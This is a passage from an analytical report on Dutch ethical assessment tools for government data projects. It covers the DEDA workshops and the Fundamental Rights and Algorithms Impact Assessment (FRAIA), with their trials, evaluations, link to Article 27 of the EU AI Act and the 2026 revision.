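The researchers also noticed the civil servants' concern for the public because company employees had shown so little of it. At one large company, a participant proposed to "pretend for the sake of the efficiency" of the project that clients did not matter. They had held only a few workshops at companies, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

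### Ethics as a box to tick

Some civil servants wanted to get the ethical assessment over with. The council of a large municipality had required one for every data project, and project managers described the resulting workshop as a *moetje*, something they simply had to do. Other participants wanted DEDA to be more like a checklist, or believed a project would be ethically sound once they had answered all the questions. Some workshops came so late that the team could hardly change the design. Participants then used the issues they had found to improve how they presented the project, for instance by calling it a pilot.

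The researchers themselves raise the objection that a municipality could use a DEDA workshop for ethics washing. The scholar Elettra Bietti uses this term for cases in which an organisation regulates its own ethical choices to avoid involving society or politics. If the council or residents later objected to the debt model, officials could reply that they had already examined the ethics with a university, even though no resident had taken part.

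The researchers answer that they act as honest brokers, the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who set out the options and leave the choice to policymakers. They tell participants that they will not approve a project and that a workshop cannot replace a political debate. They say most participants accept this, although at the end of some workshops participants asked for advice on what to do next.

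The reply is a convincing description of how the moderators behave but a weaker answer to the objection, because a municipality can advertise that it held a workshop whatever the moderators said there. Publishing the answers and action points would be a better safeguard, since outsiders could then see which problems the team found and what it did about them.

The fieldwork has other weaknesses. The organisations pay for the workshops and choose the participants, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already worry about data ethics or have to comply with a rule. The moderators are also the observers, and they help participants see that a technical choice is political, so it is difficult to know what the participants would have noticed without them. Each workshop shows a project at a single moment, usually near its start, and the researchers do not know whether the organisations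 carried out what they had decided.

In late 2019 the school began a study of how several municipalities carry out data projects, again using DEDA. In its report, Utrecht Data School (2021) advises municipalities to involve the privacy officer from the beginning to avoid delays and wasted money. By that standard, the officer who heard about a project only at the workshop was involved too late.

### Uptake and evidence of effects

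More than thirty Dutch government organisations were using DEDA by 2021, according to Franzke and colleagues. Zaanstad has required ethical reviews of its predictive data projects since September 2017, and a DEDA poster hung in its data analysts' office. Utrecht made ethical reviews mandatory in 2018. The Association of Dutch Municipalities included DEDA in its data training days and hired an adviser for it. A consulting firm, Verdonck, Klooster & Associates, took a licence to carry out the assessments. In Digital Government's *Practical insights from using the ethical tool DEDA* (2026), two employees of Wetterskip Fryslân, a regional water authority, discuss what DEDA contributed to one of their cases.

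Mandatory reviews help DEDA spread, but they also bring in reluctant participants who call it a *moetje*. Anyone can download DEDA for free, so the school cannot track everyone who uses it or how well it works when the school's moderators are not there.

Franzke and colleagues tried to measure what participants learned. At twelve workshops in 2018 and early 2019, they collected 136 questionnaires on which participants rated five statements, such as "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects," before and after the session. Scores rose on all five, most among people who had rated their knowledge as low. Answers to the five statements were reasonably consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.787).

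This is weak evidence of learning, because people who have just spent an afternoon on data ethics are likely to feel they know more about it. Those who rated themselves low at the start also had the most room to increase their ratings. The study had no comparison group and did not test participants' knowledge, and the article does not give the size of the increase. Franzke and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

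There are few outside assessments of DEDA. In a survey of ethical tools, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, criticised the nature of DEDA's questions. Franzke and colleagues replied that broad, open questions are a good way to start a discussion and that DEDA was never meant to give clear-cut answers.

The most detailed assessment is Van Wijk's (2019) master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Gezocht* ("Wanted"). Van Wijk used documents and eight interviews to compare three cases: early detection of problem debts in the municipality of Woudenberg, communication at the Ministry of General Affairs, and information exchange in healthcare. He found that DEDA brought different kinds of expertise together early, which gave teams a fuller picture of the ethical issues and helped to prevent tunnel vision. The thesis is not entirely independent, since its first reader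 was Albert Meijer, who began leading the focus area Governing the Digital Society with Schäfer later that year.

Van Wijk also found that many users did not know there was a handbook, and that DEDA had no direct place for a project's daily operation or evaluation. The school has since partly filled these gaps by requiring participants using version 4.0 to say how they will measure the project's success and when they will evaluate it. However, the new poster leaves out the 2022 poster's instruction to write down who would carry out each action point.

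## The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment and its trial in government

DEDA starts from the values of the team and its organisation. The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) adds an outside standard, the rights people have under constitutions, treaties and other law. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned it from Utrecht University. Janneke Gerards, a law professor, wrote it with Schäfer, Muis and Arthur Vankan. The Dutch version came out in 2021 and the English one in 2022.

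The ministry wanted to keep government bodies from using an algorithm before anyone had examined its consequences. In the slides *FRAIA* (2024), Muis presents the childcare benefits scandal as background. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay years of childcare benefit, which drove families into debt. It chose which claims to check using a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Early that year, the Utrecht team tested FRAIA with four public bodies, including the tax authority, as Straatman, Muis and colleagues report in *FRAIA in action* (2024).

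### The four parts

A team discusses FRAIA's questions and answers them in writing, ideally before it builds or buys an algorithm. The English version, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), includes a fictitious algorithm that predicts social security fraud, which can illustrate the whole procedure.

Part 1 is about why the organisation wants the algorithm. The team describes the problem, explains why a method without an algorithm would not be enough, and names the public values at stake, the legal basis and the people responsible. The team has to state the objective precisely enough to measure the algorithm against it later, so "fighting fraud" would be too vague. Part 2 covers the input data, including their quality and storage, and the algorithm, including its accuracy and whether anyone can explain its results.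 Part 3 is about the output, and here the team would discuss what an official does with a claim the algorithm has flagged, who supervises this and what the agency tells the public. Part 4 deals with fundamental rights.

A table at the front lists sixteen roles, from data scientist to citizen panel, and shows which parts of the assessment each should attend. Only a few, such as the project leader and the legal adviser, take part in all four.

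### The rights part, step by step

In the first of Part 4's seven steps, the team identifies the rights that the algorithm affects, using a list divided into four groups: rights of the person, freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights. The team must always check equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights together with good administration, because algorithms affect these most often. The fictitious fraud algorithm affects the protection of personal data, the ban on indirect discrimination by national origin, and the right to an effective remedy (a real chance to challenge a decision).

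The second step is to find out whether a specific law already covers the right. EU privacy law regulates personal data so fully that the team can carry out a DPIA instead of the remaining steps for that right. For discrimination, the team has to consult the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act. Discrimination is indirect when a seemingly neutral criterion, such as language, puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The law allows this only with a good justification, and the remaining steps roughly follow the requirements for one.

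Third, the team rates the seriousness of the interference as red, yellow or green. The rating depends on how close the interference comes to the core of the right and how far it goes. In the text's examples from the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced with fines is red, a partial one is yellow, and a duty to report an event is green. The fraud algorithm gets a red rating for discrimination because it would lead inspectors to check certain groups sooner, which can stigmatise them. The colour determines how much evidence the team needs from here on.

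In the fourth step, the team copies its objectives from Part 1, which in the example are combating fraud, using public money well and working efficiently. In the fifth, it judges whether the algorithm is likely to achieve them, compared with what officials achieve now. A high number of expected false alarms may be reason enough to stop, especially under a red rating. In the sixth, the team asks whether it needs this algorithm, or whether another method or an extra safeguard would do less harm. In the example, it does need the algorithm but may use it only with certain safeguards.

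The last step is to weigh the objectives against the harm. The fraud algorithm fails this step on discrimination, because a protected group could suffer heavy stigma even with the safeguards, and the benefits do not outweigh that. It passes on the right to an effective remedy. People can still appeal, although they may find it harder to know what they have to contest, so the rating is green. Because of the failure on discrimination, the team would have to change the algorithm or look for an alternative and then repeat the procedure.

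The example gives only "Yes because …" at the fifth and sixth steps, which are the hardest and where a real team would need most of its evidence. The verdict therefore depends largely on the red rating. By the text's own account, no colour is objectively right and the final weighing has no hard criteria. A team that wants to use its algorithm could choose yellow instead, but it would have to write down why, and a reader could then dispute the reason.

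### Fifteen trials

In 2023 the ministry commissioned Utrecht University and the National ICT Guild, a group of government technology specialists, to guide organisations through FRAIA and collect their feedback. Straatman and colleagues' table lists eight trials guided by Utrecht and seven by the guild, which fits the total of fifteen, though their text says each guided eight. One of the fifteen, on generative AI with the Open State Foundation, was still unfinished when they published. The others took place at seven municipalities (including two trials in The Hague), two provinces, the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate and Logius, a government IT agency.

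The ministry struggled to find participants for the trials. It first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so it opened the trials to other public bodies and still barely filled the places. Many organisations had not heard of FRAIA or had no staff to spare. Some could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right. This uncertainty is a problem for any rule that lets organisations decide when they need an assessment.

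The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an intake and an evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended a session. In Utrecht's trials, one facilitator moderated while another took field notes, much as in the DEDA workshops. Someone typed the answers into the document, which was shown on a large screen so that everyone could correct them before the group moved on.

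Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for others. The guild's facilitators found that many questions stayed rather superficial and that there was often only time to discuss data quality or performance in the abstract, but the Utrecht facilitators thought that the organisation should do the deeper work afterwards. The guild warned participants in its intake form that they would not complete "a full, in-depth FRAIA" during the trial, so the trials tested something closer to a guided introduction.

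According to Straatman and colleagues, participants who had doubted FRAIA's usefulness were "always positively surprised". They liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions, and said they now better understood why fundamental rights were worth discussing. But Straatman and colleagues add in a footnote that in some organisations only the person who had arranged the trial was enthusiastic, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

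Participants also complained that the process took a lot of time, some questions were irrelevant or unclear, and it was hard to get everyone into one room. Many organisations assumed that someone from every role in the table had to attend, so some people came without knowing why, and better-informed colleagues grew frustrated with them. Outside developers were valuable for the technical questions, but several pointed out that they would have to bill the client for their hours.

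A more serious worry was box-ticking, which the school had already met in its DEDA workshops. FRAIA gave no guidance on when an answer was good enough, and some organisations required a completed form before they would deploy certain algorithms. Straatman and colleagues stress that a team has reason to change or stop an algorithm if it finds disproportionate harm to rights, but that a favourable result does not mean the organisation should go ahead. This sensible rule is easy to miss in the original tool, whose flow chart ends with a FRAIA "completed successfully".

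Their recommendations follow from these complaints:

- **Selection:** develop a short scan to show whether an algorithm needs a full assessment, and use FRAIA only for high-risk algorithms.
- **Purpose:** decide beforehand who will receive the document, who owns it and which decision it will inform.
- **Sessions:** meet in person, with four to eight people and a moderator who has no stake in the case.
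- **Overlap:** combine FRAIA with the DPIA, since nearly all organisations found themselves answering similar questions twice.
- **Support:** create a pool of moderators for the whole government, mainly to help small organisations.

They advise strongly against skipping any of the four parts, even though participants had asked for a shorter version.

### What the trials can show

The trials are good evidence about how to run a session but much weaker evidence about the algorithms. The organisations had volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the feedback more positive and the algorithms less controversial. Almost all the organisations also brought an algorithm they had already developed or were using, so the trials provide little evidence of what FRAIA can do while a team is still free to choose another solution.

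The people who guided the sessions also collected the feedback, and some of them came from the group that had made the tool. Participants may have been reluctant to criticise it directly to them, particularly as one question asked about the "nicest aspect" of FRAIA. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* reports that participants also said they valued outside guidance, which the school sells. That finding may well be right, but it would be more convincing if it came from someone who didn't sell such guidance.

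Participants' satisfaction does not show whether any algorithm became less harmful. Utrecht's facilitators did not normally have access to the completed documents, and nobody compared the algorithms before and after the sessions. In some cases, the discussion uncovered ethical problems serious enough for the team to take the case back to those responsible, which is the closest thing to a concrete effect. These problems did not involve fundamental rights, and FRAIA's questions would not automatically have caught them.

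A later evaluation for the ministry, by Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined ten completed assessments, each with 57 questions. In four, nearly all the answers were complete and reasoned. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Six privacy assessments (DPIAs) from the same group of organisations were more consistently well argued, perhaps because organisations have had to do DPIAs for years.

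The ministry had invited dozens of organisations but only five sent documents, so the general standard may be lower. Blijden and colleagues also judged only whether the answers fitted the questions and were consistent with each other, and could not tell whether they were true.

Blijden and colleagues found that FRAIA had started an ethical discussion in every organisation, including those with poor documents. This supports Straatman and colleagues' view of it as a tool for conversation. FRAIA is less helpful for accountability, because a citizen or councillor who was not at the meeting can rely only on the document. Blijden and colleagues also concluded that teams still too often answered from the organisation's point of view rather than that of the people the algorithm might affect.

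### From recommendation to legal duty

In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to make assessments such as FRAIA mandatory before it uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A 2023 motion asked the government to make such assessments mandatory for all high-risk algorithms in central government and to list those algorithms in the public Algorithm Register. The cabinet replied that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment, and that organisations could publish the results in the register.

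In practice, the obligation was still not strictly binding. More than three years after the first motion, the ministry wrote to the Senate that it recommended FRAIA and encouraged publication, and that it was exploring how to make assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights before they start using it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm those groups risk. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

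FRAIA goes further than Article 27 of the AI Act in two ways. Article 27 mostly requires a description and does not oblige an organisation to show that the system is better than the alternatives or that its benefits justify the harm. FRAIA addresses these questions in its fifth, sixth and seventh steps. It also covers algorithms that are not AI. The guidance to the new version, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an expert-written rule that flags a file for investigation if it contains more than three errors in a year. Such a rule probably falls outside the AI Act because it was not learned from data.

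The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many in public benefits, education and policing. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay applies to organisations that use such systems as well as to those that supply them.

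### The 2026 version

In February 2026, the ministry published a second version of FRAIA, which Utrecht University had developed with the research firm Dialogic. Gerards, Muis, Julia Straatman, Vankan and Max Boiten wrote it. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) names three main changes: a simpler questionnaire, a separate guidance document, and markings on the questions that correspond to Article 27. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with the first version.

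The rights part now relies more on lawyers. In the new questionnaire, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), the whole team first brainstorms about the rights that an algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows these down to the ones it will affect. A lawyer then checks whether legislation or case law already settles the matter. The team rates the seriousness of the interference and discusses effectiveness and alternatives only if the law does not fully settle it. With the fraud algorithm, equal treatment law might therefore decide the case before the team had to rate anything.

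The final weighing has moved to a new fifth part, where the team also writes its advice and lists action points and remaining risks. A political or administrative superior then decides and has to say whether the remaining risks are acceptable. This at least settles who makes the choice, which was often unclear in the DEDA workshops.

Several other changes respond to the trials. The guidance marks each role as essential, desirable or optional, recommends a moderator with no stake in the case, and asks for at least two people who understand the technology, so the team does not depend on one expert. For monitoring after deployment, it suggests the Data School's performance review for AI. The new version does not include the separate quick scan that Straatman and colleagues and Blijden and colleagues had both recommended, and the DPIA remains separate.

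The revised version may not save much time either. The questionnaire shrank from 99 pages to 52, largely because the explanations moved to the guidance. But it has 68 numbered questions before the closing part, compared with 57 in the whole first version. Teams can skip some of them, depending on the type of algorithm and the lawyer's findings. The suggested sessions still add up to five hours, not counting the lawyer's research.

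Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) presents the new version as a way to meet the duty under Article 27. The new version covers the required subjects, but the EU's AI Office was still working on an official template when it appeared, so organisations may have to adapt their answers.

FRAIA is harder to apply to generative AI. A municipality that buys a chatbot usually cannot find out what data the supplier trained it on, and may have too many uses in mind to state one clear objective. Gerards and colleagues advise teams to assess specific uses, ask the supplier for documentation, and assume that the model is biased. They then advise teams to examine the output for bias and decide what they can do about it.
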